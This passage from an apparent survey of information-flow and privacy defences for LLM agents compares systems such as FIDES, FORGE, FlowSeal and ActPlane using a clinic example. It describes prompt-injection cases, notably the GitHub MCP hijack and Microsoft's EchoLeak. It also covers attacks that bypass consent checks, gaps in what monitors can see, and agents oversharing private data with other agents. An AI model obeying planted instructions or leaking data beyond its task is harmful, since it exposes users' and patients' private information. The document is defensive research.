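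x ∈ Facts(A) ⇒ there is a sink s ∈ S with x ∈ Output(s) and Sources(x) ⊆ Allowed(s)

Allowed(s) is the information the program authorises for the steps leading to s. Permission to release one fact in a notification does not extend to the other facts in it.

Purpose noninterference means that differences irrelevant to the program can't affect the saved facts. Two observations O₁ and O₂ are equivalent for a program P, written O₁ ≡ₚ O₂, if every leaf that feeds a sink gives the same result for both. The property is then

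O₁ ≡ₚ O₂ ⇒ Facts(A(O₁)) = Facts(A(O₂))

Suppose one notification is about a budget meeting at three and another about a meeting with a divorce lawyer at nine. Both give the answer "yes", so the agent saves the same fact. The proof follows the graph. If the leaves give equal results, so does each later step, including the sinks.

Both properties hold only relative to the compiled program. If the small model misinterprets the question and the compiler produces a program that releases the meeting time, the agent saves the time without violating either property. The proofs also assume that each leaf collects the right kind of information, and they cover saved facts but not the side effects of actions. Chen and colleagues tested separately, by experiment, how well the program matches the user's request.

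### What the Purpose IR experiments found

The main test had 1,200 cases, split equally across three frameworks for running agents. Purpose IR kept unauthorised content out of the saved state in 99.6% of cases and preserved the result the task needed in 83.3%. Every case that preserved the result also met the privacy requirement, so the combined score, the share of cases that did both, was also 83.3%. The best high-privacy rival, a version of FIDES, reached 99.1% on privacy but only 55.8% on the combined score. Chen and colleagues built this rival around the same small language model, so the gap is weak evidence about how FIDES would perform with a larger one.

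A flat list of permitted fields achieved the same scores as the graph on these 1,200 tasks, none of which required the program to combine several values. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a separate test with 300 tasks that did. The small model and the compiler together produced a program with the right meaning in 194 of them, and a model with 27 billion parameters raised this to 288. The translation errors made the programs less useful, but no private content leaked in any of the 300 tasks with either model.

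Chen and colleagues also used PrivacyLens, a benchmark of 493 recorded agent runs that each end in a privacy-sensitive action. With Purpose IR, 77.3% of the final actions were both private and helpful, compared with 66.9% for the next-best method. The FIDES version passed the privacy check more often than Purpose IR (95.9% against 86.6%) but was helpful in only 37.3% of the runs. A language model judged both privacy and helpfulness.

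In Purpose IR, "purpose" means the user's task, not the purpose the clinic stated to its patients, so the program compiled for the manager's upload would presumably list the advertising service as a sink.

### A certificate for one request

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* also starts from the user's request, but uses it to restrict tool calls. Its certificate lists the kinds of action the request allows and forbids, the records it covers, the largest permitted effect and an expiry time. The design derives these limits from the user's authenticated message and does not let attachments or tool results set or change them.

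Before the agent plans, the software hides tools that the request doesn't justify. If a user asks to view this period's records and summarise any anomalies, the software hides the export tool, even though the agent's credentials allow exports. The software then checks the values in each proposed call. For a request to find duplicate records and delete the one the user approves, it issues one certificate for the search and, after the user has chosen a record, another for the deletion.

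The certificate can only remove permissions from the operator's existing policy, so even a badly wrong certificate can't give the agent a new tool. Keeping the agent within the request is harder. The certificate must be at least as narrow as a correct reading of the request, and the software must not underestimate what a call will do.

Three open-weight models, tested as certificate writers, correctly identified the kind of action in 73% to 85% of requests, but the exact limits on records in only 18% to 58%. At the clinic, a mistake in these limits might produce a certificate that allows the agent to move an appointment but doesn't specify whose.

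The same models then ran the whole system. In 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request, it carried out no unsafe actions but accepted 40 as drafts for a person to review. It completed none of 108 harmless requests without review and produced a usable draft for 36. It is unclear how much the certificates helped prevent unsafe actions, because the gateway underneath already turned many risky changes into drafts and the study had no matching run without certificates.

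When the researchers applied stricter checks to the recorded trials, all 40 unsafe drafts were rejected, but the number of harmless drafts that passed fell from 36 to 15. Newer models would probably write better certificates, but even an accurate certificate would not cover how the data a tool returns is used later. For example, the clinic's certificate could allow the agent to read Ms Lee's record and save a note without showing whether her diagnosis had passed from the record into the note.

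### A ceiling set by the data owner

A certificate can be broader than the request requires and still comply with the operator's existing policy. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the limits set by that policy. It describes Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), a gateway between agents and business software. The party responsible for a data source writes an owner policy, which sets the most that any agent may do with the data. An agent policy can then restrict a particular agent further.

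The gateway can refuse a call, hold it for approval or narrow a database query. When the reply comes back, the gateway can remove records and fields before the model receives them. Millstone and colleagues prove that adding an agent policy never allows more than the owner policy alone. If Π(S) is what owner policy S permits and Π(S, A) is what remains after adding agent policy A, then

Π(S, A) ≤ Π(S)

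The gateway refuses every call by default, and a call can be permitted only if an owner rule allows it. The agent policy adds restrictions. A query must satisfy the conditions of both policies, the lower of the two record limits applies, and the reply keeps only the fields that both policies allow. The proof assumes that every call passes through the gateway, that no agent can pose as another, and that the gateway correctly identifies the fields in each system.

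In this structure, the owner policy could reflect the clinic's privacy notice to patients, and each agent's policy could reflect that agent's job. An employee setting up a new agent could not then accidentally give it access to phone numbers for advertising. But an agent policy applies to all of an agent's work, so a request to move Ms Lee's appointment would not by itself restrict the agent to her record.

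The experiments consisted of 3,621 trials in simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two programs for managing work requests. Millstone and colleagues counted a failure whenever protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through. With four models and written rules in the prompt, the failure rate was 57.6%. Adding OBPE reduced it to 0.2%.

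The agents fulfilled 60.9% of requests with OBPE and 79.1% without it. Part of this drop was intended, because the policy was supposed to refuse or hold 12 of the 71 tasks. The share of trials that were both safe and useful rose from 22.0% to 58.9%, according to the main judge, a language model. Only five tasks were supposed to pass through unchanged, which is too few to estimate how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work.

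The agent still inferred some protected information. In four trials, it worked out a protected email address from a person's name and the organisation's usual address format. In another, OBPE removed the email field from the reply, but the agent filtered records by that field and learned about its contents from the number of matches.

Millstone and colleagues acknowledge that OBPE cannot correct an owner policy that is valid but mistaken. The data owner here is the clinic, not the patient, so the clinic could raise the ceiling to allow the upload and the proof would still hold.

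### Datalog rules over a graph of events

Some restrictions depend on what has already happened in a run, such as whether someone approved an action or where an address came from. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built FORGE for such rules. It records messages, tool calls and results as events in a graph, with an edge wherever one event may have influenced a later one. The policy is written in Datalog, a logic language that derives new facts from known facts. In plain words, one example policy has three rules:

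- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event.
- An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input or depends on an event that carries one.
- FORGE must deny an action that sends data outside if the action is tainted and carries a secret.

Before each action, the monitor derives everything that follows from the rules and the recorded events. If the result includes a denial, the monitor blocks the action, even if another rule allows it. Blocking is guaranteed only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and records every relevant dependency.

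FORGE uses a policy that people fix before the run. Palumbo and colleagues contrast this with Conseca, an earlier system in which a language model writes a policy for each task. Conseca can adapt to requests that nobody anticipated, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy reflects the user's intent. FORGE can also use a language model to translate written rules into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues require two checks before anyone deploys the result. The coverage check tests whether each written requirement has a formal rule, and the faithfulness check tests whether each formal rule is based on a written requirement.

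Researchers tested FORGE on τ²-Bench, a benchmark for customer service agents, after translating hundreds of lines of rules for an airline and a shop into policies. Average task success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. FORGE explains its refusals, so an agent can often correct itself. It blocked at least one call in 68 airline trials, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of them.

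The Datalog translation of the airline's rules did not enforce the limit of one tool call at a time. Agents made several calls at once in about 34% of the turns in which they used tools, both with and without FORGE.

Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies within FORGE on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and a simple defence that repeats the user's request. The FIDES policy blocks consequential calls once the context contains untrusted text. The other policy checks the origin of individual values, such as the recipient's address.

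| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| With the FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| With checks on individual values | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The two policies were about equally secure, but the more precise one let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks.

FORGE can also check the wording of a message. In a demonstration with OpenClaw, a framework for personal assistants, a manager's agent asks whether Alex is free that week. Alex's agent drafts a reply that mentions doctor's appointments, a family dinner and stress at work. FORGE blocks the draft because a rule permits only times, and the second version gives nothing else. The clinic could use a similar rule to keep diagnoses out of appointment notes. But FORGE relies on a language model to recognise the reasons in the text, and Palumbo and colleagues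 warn that missing one would be a privacy breach.

### Wide, narrow and vague policies

A policy can allow too much, like the rule that admitted every nurse, or too little, like the FIDES policy on many AgentDojo tasks. *ActGov* (2026) revises policies to address both errors, using records of harmless tasks to help find rules that are too strict and successful attacks to help find missing conditions. A language model proposes the changes, and the system deploys them only after a formal check confirms that the new policy preserves a set of fixed security conditions.

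Correcting one error can cause the other. Purpose IR withholds an answer when a request for one value returns several candidates. When Chen and colleagues removed this restriction, successful cases rose from 1,000 to 1,014, but private cases fell from 1,195 to 1,185.

Neither kind of testing helps if the policy faithfully reflects a vague purpose. Suppose the clinic had told patients it would use their data "to run the practice and keep in touch". A rule that allows the advertising upload could be a fair translation of that sentence. It would pass FORGE's coverage and faithfulness checks, and a tester working from the same sentence might count the upload as legitimate.

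The notice would be at fault because it would be too broad in the same way as Scatter Lab's terms. The clinic could expect a faithful translation to block the upload only if its notice distinguished appointment messages from advertising.

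## How data loses its label between tools

Even a policy that matches the clinic's notice exactly can fail if data reaches a check without its label. For example, a receptionist might export patients' phone numbers to a spreadsheet to send reminders, and months later an agent might open the file as ordinary text, without its label. This is laundering, which means moving data through tools, memory or rewording so that its label disappears or no longer blocks its use. Laundering often happens in ordinary work, without bad intent.

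### What disappears along the way

Data sometimes loses its label when an agent stores it or passes it on. For example, an agent may save a diagnosis in a file, in its memory or in a message to a helper, and the program that reads it back receives the text without the label. The software that checks a later tool call then has no label to use.

Systems that recognise data by comparing text, such as PACE's search for registered secrets, can miss data that has been reworded. Software that compares meanings does better, although each further summary resembles the original less.

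Data can also affect which action the agent takes without any of its text appearing in that action. For example, the outside cleaning firm could infer an infection from a disinfection order. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which does not cover this kind of leak.

Data can keep its label across every tool and still leak. DelegateGuard let confidential details into public code comments because the comment tool was an authorised sink, and better tracking would not have prevented this.

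### The GitHub and Copilot incidents

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) described how an attacker could use a public GitHub issue to take control of a developer's agent and make it expose data from private repositories. The agent worked through GitHub's MCP server, which acts on the user's own account, so the agent could also read the user's private data (heise online, *Attack via GitHub MCP server*). The researchers carried out the published case as a demonstration.

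DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers considered the problem architectural and found no flaw in the server's code. Developers could avoid it by checking and approving each action, but the researchers suspected that many had chosen to "always allow" the agent's actions. The account had permission for each call, and the private data never had a label, so nothing recorded that the text going into a public place came from a private one.

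In August, GitHub (2025) announced that the server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. Scanning helps prevent credential theft, since credentials usually have a recognisable format, but it would probably miss a private business plan. The labels that Microsoft and GitHub later added to the server address the cause more directly, because they record which repository the text came from.

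In June 2025 Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a person's work email, files and chats. To exploit it, an outsider only had to send an email. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a later question, the email's text could influence the answer, and displaying the answer could send internal data to an outside server without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said none had been affected.

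In EchoLeak, data left through the answer to the user, which a monitor that checks only tool calls would not examine. Costa and colleagues treat such answers as harmless in the basic version of FIDES, but say the software can also check the policy before an answer. An operator whose chat window loads outside content would need that option.

### Leaks between agents

An agent can share too much data while preparing an answer, even when the answer itself is acceptable. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent, then returned an appointment confirmation with nothing wrong in it.

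El Yagoubi and colleagues' benchmark contains 1,000 scenarios from health care, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario has 29 sensitive fields, and the task requires three of them. Any other field that appears in the final answer, a message between agents or shared memory counts as a leak, even when every agent belongs to the same organisation. The benchmark is therefore closer to a test of data minimisation than of data theft. They ran the scenarios on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated work to a second agent, and obtained 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

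| Where unneeded data appeared | Single agent | Coordinator and worker |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Not applicable | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Not applicable | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

In 41.7% of all runs with two agents, data leaked into the messages or memory but not into the final answer. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this as the share of violations that output checks miss, but that understates the problem because only 68.9% of runs leaked at all. A check of final answers would have missed about 60% of the runs with a leak.

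Attacks made little difference to how often messages leaked, which was in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% to 70.6% of runs with one. Most of the leakage therefore resembles the clinic's second case, in which nobody tricks the agent. The set-up mattered more. In a smaller test of four popular agent frameworks, also without attacks, messages leaked 28% to 35% of the time. All five models in the main test date from 2024, so current models may leak less. Results also varied widely between models, with leaks in 96.2% of runs with Mistral Large and 28.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

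Filters on the final answer did not reduce leaks through other channels. In tests without an attacker, one filter reduced leaks in answers from 48% to 1%, while leaks in messages and memory stayed at 31%. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a prototype that removed unneeded fields from messages and memory as well. In 120 scenarios, it cut those leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. The share of completed tasks fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some helpers needed data the prototype had removed.

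These scenarios involve one task at a time. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tests agents that several people in an organisation share. In this setting, one user's information can reach another through common memory or messages between agents.

### Tracing data through memory and rewording

A filter on messages still has to recognise the data. In 82% of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues classified, the model had rephrased the information, so a search for exact strings or known formats would have missed it.

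Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, approach the problem with NeuroTaint, a program that examines an agent's log after a run and looks for paths from untrusted sources to sensitive sinks:

1. It builds a graph of the agent's tool calls. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores the labels alongside it and restores them when a later session retrieves the item.
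2. At each sink, it compares the outgoing data with every source that the graph connects to it. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source earlier, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning. It also compares long sources piece by piece, because one relevant paragraph can get lost in a whole web page.
3. If it finds no match, it tests whether the source influenced the decision to make the call.

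For the last step, Cai and colleagues compare the actual run, Π, with an imagined run, Π′, in which neutral text replaces the source. A source has an implicit influence on a tool call if none of its content appears in the call and

call ∉ Π′ or arguments(Π′) ≠ arguments(Π)

NeuroTaint uses a language model to predict whether the agent would have made a different tool call, or none, without the source, and this prediction can be wrong.

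The researchers tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Half of the scenarios are positive, meaning that a source reaches or influences a sink. In the other half, a source and a sink may appear in the same run, but the source does not reach or influence the sink. The table groups the 200 positive scenarios by how the data travels and compares NeuroTaint with a baseline modelled on FIDES.

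| How the data travels | Scenarios | NeuroTaint found | FIDES baseline found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied wording or a marker | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Small parts of a long source | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Rewording over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Influence on the agent's choice | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Other cases | 13 | 12 | 4 |

Seven of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved repeated rewording. It also raised 16 false alarms, including one in each of the 14 scenarios where the outgoing text covered the same topic as the source but did not come from it. This weakness matters in a clinic, where notes about two patients with the same condition resemble each other.

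The FIDES baseline raised 106 false alarms because it treated a path from source to sink as strong evidence of a flow. This caution is deliberate, since FIDES is built to prevent forbidden flows. The baseline's missed cases are harder to explain, because many of TaintBench's influence scenarios involve untrusted text that changes the agent's next action, which the trusted-action policy in FIDES guards against.

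The baseline also raised no alarms in the 80 scenarios on four of the frameworks, but found 108 of the 160 positive scenarios on the other 16. Part of the gap may therefore come from how Cai and colleagues connected or configured the baseline. They report that its labels disappeared when a session ended, but the formal design by Costa and colleagues also labels any stored data that a tool may have changed. A memory that kept those labels could return them in the next session, as SPA does with its stored results.

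The main tests used GPT-4.1 mini to run the agents. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint found only 54.7% of the positive scenarios. The stronger model may have stopped some attacks before any data reached a sink, and the benchmark still counted those scenarios as positive. NeuroTaint adds about a quarter of a second per run. It works after the event, so it can alert an operator to a leak but can't prevent it.

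A correct alert does not establish whether data was used for a permitted purpose. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that influences a decision from evidence that supports it, since a tool result can affect what an agent does without justifying it. NeuroTaint might establish that a treatment record influenced an appointment note, but the clinic would still have to decide whether the appointment required that information. The paper catalogues 26 benchmarks and datasets and finds none that tests the complete chain of provenance. It also finds little reporting of logs that reveal tampering, which an investigator would need if the operator were under suspicion.

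### A taint tracker outside the model

An outsider may also obtain data through ordinary requests, without prompt injection. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studies such attacks. The agent discloses private information because the model does not recognise that the outsider is requesting it. The disclosure may look like routine shared work, follow from what the agent leaves unchanged, or happen on a different channel from the request.

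These attacks defeat defences that consist of instructions to the model. One existing defence gave the model a strict procedure for checking identity and consent. With this defence, the model leaked 1.9% to 3.0% of sensitive items under earlier attacks, but 43.8% to 75.6% under the new ones. The procedure began only when the model recognised a request for information, so an attacker who prevented that recognition avoided all the checks.

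Shim and colleagues therefore built FlowSeal, which places the check in code between the agent and its tools:

1. The owner of the data, or software that reads existing access lists, registers each sensitive record with its owner and permitted recipients.
2. When a tool returns a result, FlowSeal searches it for registered records and adds any it finds to the list of tainted data. A summary based on two records needs permission for both.
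3. Before the agent writes or shares anything, FlowSeal looks up the destination. It allows trusted recipients and blocks known bad ones.
4. For an unknown recipient, a separate language model receives only the tainted records and the proposed output. It answers "safe" or "blocked".

FlowSeal comes with a proof that nothing derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised destination unless a separate language model wrongly answers "safe". The proof assumes that every write passes through FlowSeal. The code ensures that the check runs, but the model still judges whether a sentence reveals a diagnosis. The model is harder to mislead because it does not receive the conversation.

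Across eight kinds of attack, agents with FlowSeal leaked at most 3.3% of sensitive items. Agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FlowSeal, 44.7% with the strict consent procedure, and 75.9% with a simpler version of that procedure. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, one of the new attacks obtained 34.7% of the sensitive items from an agent with an existing defence and none from an agent with FlowSeal.

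FlowSeal depends heavily on the separate model. When Shim and colleagues replaced the model's answer with "safe" every time, one of the attacks obtained 24.9% of the sensitive items. When they replaced it with "blocked", the figure fell to 1.3%, but the agents completed no harmless tasks. The taint tracker can detect that the agent has read a private record, but not whether a reply reveals it. Agents using FlowSeal also shared only 32.7% of the records whose owners would have agreed to share them, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under the other defences in that test, mainly because they asked for consent less often.

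The paper incorrectly says that the language model performs all policy enforcement in FIDES. In the algorithm that Costa and colleagues published, ordinary software makes the policy check and stops the run if a call fails. The model chooses which calls to propose, but it can't skip the check or lower the conversation's label, so a persuasive request could mislead the model without turning off the check.

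Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES because they thought it was designed for a different purpose and could not easily connect it to their benchmarks, so their results don't show how it would perform. Its permitted-reader policy should apply to a shared document however the outsider phrases the request, as long as the document's label lists everyone who can read it. FIDES is more likely to fail when the agent discloses information by leaving something unchanged, since there may be no outgoing text to check.

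### Labels in the operating system

A monitor that examines tool calls can also miss what happens after a call begins. For example, an agent may run a script with a single call, and the script may then open files, start other programs and connect to the internet. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts the labels in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs must go through to reach files and the network.

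ActPlane labels processes (running programs), files and network connections. A label spreads when a process starts another process, reads or writes a file, or makes a connection. In one example, a process reads a file of settings that must not reach the network and gets the file's label. If the process later tries to connect to an outside server, ActPlane blocks the connection. This works even if the contents have been reworded, because the label belongs to the process. The kernel stores each object's labels as 64 bits and combines two sets of labels (their join) with a single "or" operation.

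Agents can write rules for ActPlane, since they can find out which files and commands a general instruction refers to. An agent can't weaken rules loaded before it started, and any helper programs inherit those rules. When ActPlane refuses an action, it gives the agent a reason.

Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with other systems on 190 recorded coding sessions, 114 of which broke a rule. The agent ended up complying in 86 of those 114 sessions with ActPlane, 41 with FIDES, and 44 with a language model that screened each tool call. When ActPlane gave no explanations, the agent complied in only 27. Some violations happened inside scripts and others behind harmless-looking commands. The systems that checked only tool calls missed almost all of the second kind. ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 sessions that broke no rule, nearly always because a rule was too broad.

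Many of these rules concerned software development, such as running tests before saving a change, so the comparison provides little evidence about personal data. A second experiment used 361 workplace and personal assistant tasks that tempted the agent to do something unsafe. ActPlane reduced unsafe outcomes from 106 to 28. It increased running time by 1.9% to 8.4% on two separate workloads.

ActPlane does not inspect the contents of files, so it can't separate an appointment time from a diagnosis in the same document. A model's context poses a similar problem, because an agent that runs as one process collects the labels of everything it has read. This causes the same label creep as in the basic version of FIDES.

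Some of the 28 remaining unsafe outcomes were harmful chat messages, which left no trace in the operating system. In others, the agent changed a database or uploaded a file inside a separate service that ActPlane did not monitor. ActPlane also can't track data on a remote server once it has allowed the connection. For many agents, the model runs on such a server, so a rule that kept patient data off the network entirely would also prevent the model from receiving that data.

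### Which routes each defence closes

The table assumes that each system intercepts the relevant actions and that somebody has labelled the original data correctly.

| Defence | Data saved and read back | Reworded data | Data that only affects a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on final answers | Not covered | Covered in the answer only | Not covered |
| FIDES | Covered if the storage keeps labels | Covered | Covered for untrusted text, but not for secrets |
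| SPA | Covered | Covered | Covered when the plan contains the choice |
| NeuroTaint | Usually found afterwards | Often found afterwards | Usually found afterwards |
| FlowSeal | Covered for records it recognises | Depends on a language model | Depends on a language model |
| ActPlane | Covered on the same machine | Covered for whole files and processes | Covered when a labelled process attempts a forbidden action |

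FIDES, SPA and ActPlane handle rewording without comparing text. They label everything that might depend on the data, so they also restrict text that does not depend on it. NeuroTaint and FlowSeal try to determine what a particular text contains, which makes them more selective but lets some leaks through.

At the clinic, FIDES might block a note that only gives a new appointment time, while FlowSeal could let it through. But FlowSeal would stop a reworded diagnosis only if its language model recognised the diagnosis. FIDES can block a tool call that sends records to a stranger, but blocking a script that sends the records itself would require a check like ActPlane's.

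The exported spreadsheet could lead to the third case, the upload of phone numbers to an advertising service, without anyone deciding to break the clinic's promise. ActPlane could keep the label on the file as long as the file stayed on a computer that ActPlane monitors. If an employee emailed the spreadsheet to the advertising company, none of these systems could track it there.

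## Over-restriction and who may lift a label

Labels can also restrict too much by staying on text that doesn't need them, a problem called label creep. Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce it, but each either risks removing a label that is still needed or requires someone to decide that a restriction no longer applies, which is a legal decision for purpose restrictions.

### Why a model's output inherits every label

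In an ordinary program, each operation has a defined effect. For example, the result of adding two numbers depends only on those numbers. But a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can draw on everything earlier in the context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concludes that, for now, a system can only assume that the output carries the labels of all the inputs. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies IFC to the command line that agents use, follows the same rule. It also gives each file a single label, so one restricted line restricts the whole file.

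If the operator intersects permitted purposes, as Meta does, an agent can run out of them after a few files. Suppose the clinic's agent reads contact details, which it may use for appointments and billing, and then a questionnaire, which it may use for appointments and research. Anything it writes afterwards may serve only

{appointments, billing} ∩ {appointments, research} = {appointments}

If the agent then opens a file that the clinic may use only for research, nothing remains:

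{appointments} ∩ {research} = ∅

Reading more data can't restore a purpose the label has lost, because intersecting the label with another set of purposes never adds to it. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove the equivalent for labels that record readers and trust. They also show that such a label can narrow only a limited number of times. A label with three purposes can narrow at most three times, and in this example each file removed one purpose.

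The cautious rule is usually right about a single call. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined calls to language models in open-source programs and found that 12% to 14% of the inputs did not reach the output, for instance because the model ignored them or refused the request. The rule would be wrong only about those inputs. But an agent makes many calls in one conversation, and an unnecessary label from an early call restricts all the later ones.

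### How far system design helps

An operator can reduce label creep by arranging its agents differently. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a simulation without language models. The simulation used over 9,000 abstract tasks of up to 20 tool calls, in which some calls needed the results of others. The simulator divided the calls among several agents and marked some calls as sensitive. An agent that received anything sensitive kept a high-sensitivity label from then on. Utility loss was the share of tool calls that introduced this label or ran under it.

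The simulation covered nine fixed networks, including a star, a ring, a hierarchy and a mesh in which every agent can contact every other. Denser networks, which have more of the possible links, lost less utility, even though the extra links give data more routes. In a sparse network, a result often has to pass through other agents on its way, and each of them picks up its label. The rank correlation between density and loss was -0.96, but it rests on only nine networks. With four sensitive calls in a task, the star lost about five percentage points more utility than an ideal network with exactly the links the task needed, and the ring lost about three points more.

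Using more agents also reduced the loss, because each agent's context kept some labels apart from the rest. But it gives the operator more links to monitor. A mesh of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 links, so 5 agents have 10 links and 20 have 190. The links need monitoring because agents often pass each other data they don't need, as in the AgentLeak tests. Gregory and colleagues suggest sparser random networks as a compromise, since one type came close to the mesh's performance with about 70% fewer links.

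Confining the sensitive tools to certain agents lowered the loss of utility in every network. At the clinic, for example, only one agent could open treatment records. Even the ideal network lost some utility, because agents have to pass on sensitive data when a task needs it. Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone cannot prevent label creep and that operators also need a way to remove labels.

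The simulation may overstate the loss because it counts every call under a high-sensitivity label, including calls that a policy would allow. But purpose labels could cause a larger loss than the simulation estimates, because two of them can combine into a label that allows nothing. Combining two sensitive results produces another sensitive result, which an agent may still use in some places.

### Separate contexts

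The bluntest remedy is to erase the agent's context between tasks. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) calls this secure but notes that the agent may become less useful, since it loses what it has learned. Hiding data from the planning model involves a similar trade-off. Costa and colleagues found that a planner that never opened its hidden variables would have been secure even without policy checks, but such a planner can't choose its next step based on an email's contents.

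APPA is a compromise. It lets an agent read restricted data in a temporary branch:

1. The branch starts with a copy of the conversation and its current label. The main agent fixes the form of the answer in advance, such as yes or no, a number within limits or a choice from a closed list. Free text is not allowed.
2. The branch reads the restricted data, which narrows the branch's own label and leaves the main agent's label alone.
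3. Software checks that the answer has the right form and discards the branch's conversation.
4. The main agent receives the answer with whatever label the operator's rules assign to it.

The answers resemble the typed answers in FIDES. Kravchenko and colleagues stress that putting an answer in a valid form does not by itself declassify it. If a branch reads a treatment record and returns "45 minutes", the number still comes from the record, and planted text could have made the branch return a false number. The clinic has to decide beforehand whether a treatment's length may circulate as appointment data. Discarding a branch also doesn't undo its external actions, such as sending an email.

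Agents with APPA completed 87% to 91% of tasks on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office workflows, depending on the model and prompt. None of the attacks succeeded in 600 runs. When Kravchenko and colleagues removed branches from an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, task completion fell from 88% to 56.5%.

### Keeping only the labels that mattered

Another approach is to find out which inputs the answer needed. Suppose someone asks the clinic's agent for the time of Ms Lee's appointment, and the context contains both the calendar and her treatment record. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, would handle this as follows:

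1. The model answers with everything in its context.
2. Software removes the documents with stricter labels, here the treatment record, and measures how likely the model would be to give the same answer without them.
3. If the answer is almost as likely as before, the model writes a new answer from the remaining documents. The new answer carries only their labels.

The third step protects the removed data when the software misjudges a document's influence. The treatment record is no longer in the context, so the new answer can't repeat anything from it, though it may be worse.

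Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on two Llama 2 models. In 20 agent conversations where a looser label was possible, the method found it 17 times with the smaller model and 19 times with the larger. It did less well on a set of news articles, where the smaller model improved 57% of the improvable labels and the larger improved 39%. The method needs extra model calls, and their number can grow quickly with the number of different labels. An outsider can also add distracting text that keeps the label strict, which makes the agent less useful but not less safe.

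Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, removes labels without generating a second answer. It records the model's attention to each input while the model produces the output, and it was trained on annotated examples to recognise which attention patterns indicate real use. Xu and colleagues prove that a weak attention signal can't rule out a flow, so they set the cut-off statistically, to miss no more than a chosen share of real flows on average. On AgentDojo tasks, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the real flows. A FIDES-style policy still stopped all 34 tool calls that would have carried out an attack.

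A mistake does more harm here than in the method of Siddiqui and colleagues, because the restricted text stays in the output and only its label disappears. If 1,000 pieces of patient data reached the agent's outputs in a month, a miss rate of 1% would leave about ten without labels, and the rate would be the same whether those ten were appointment times or diagnoses. The statistical bound also assumes that new calls resemble the ones used to set the cut-off, and an attacker has good reason to make them different.

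### Measuring how much information flows

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing all-or-nothing labels with "fuzzy" ones that record how much information an output carries about each source. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, put a version of this into practice. Their software makes small changes to the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and calculates how far the probabilities of the next token move. The score is

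½ · Σ log₂(1 + τλᵢ)

where τ is the size of the changes and each λᵢ measures how strongly the output responds to a change in one direction. If no change affects the output, every λᵢ is 0 and so is the score. Otherwise the score is a number of bits. In one example, an applicant's CV contains a planted instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. The planted text scores 82 bits, the employer's hiring criteria 27 and the remaining text 16.

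Xu and colleagues point out that scores of this kind shrink towards zero when the model is almost certain of its output. Suppose the clinic's agent reads a record that plainly mentions an infection and answers "yes" to a question about it. Small changes to the record would hardly affect that answer, so the score would be low even though the answer reveals the infection. In their tests on the outputs the models were most confident about, GIF ranked a real flow above a spurious one 62.5% to 75.3% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 90.9% to 96.0% for Sightline.

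Even with a perfect measurement, the operator would still have to choose a limit, and the number of bits is a poor guide to harm. Whether a patient has an infection is at most one bit, while a harmless list of appointment times contains far more. Štorek and colleagues acknowledge that their score does not show whether an influence is harmful, since a user's request may require private information. They therefore pass the highest-scoring passages to a language model, which acts as the declassifier by allowing or denying the action. Given these passages, the small model Qwen 3 8B matched GPT-5.5 on two prompt injection benchmarks at less than an eightieth of the cost.

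### Planning around the policy and asking a person

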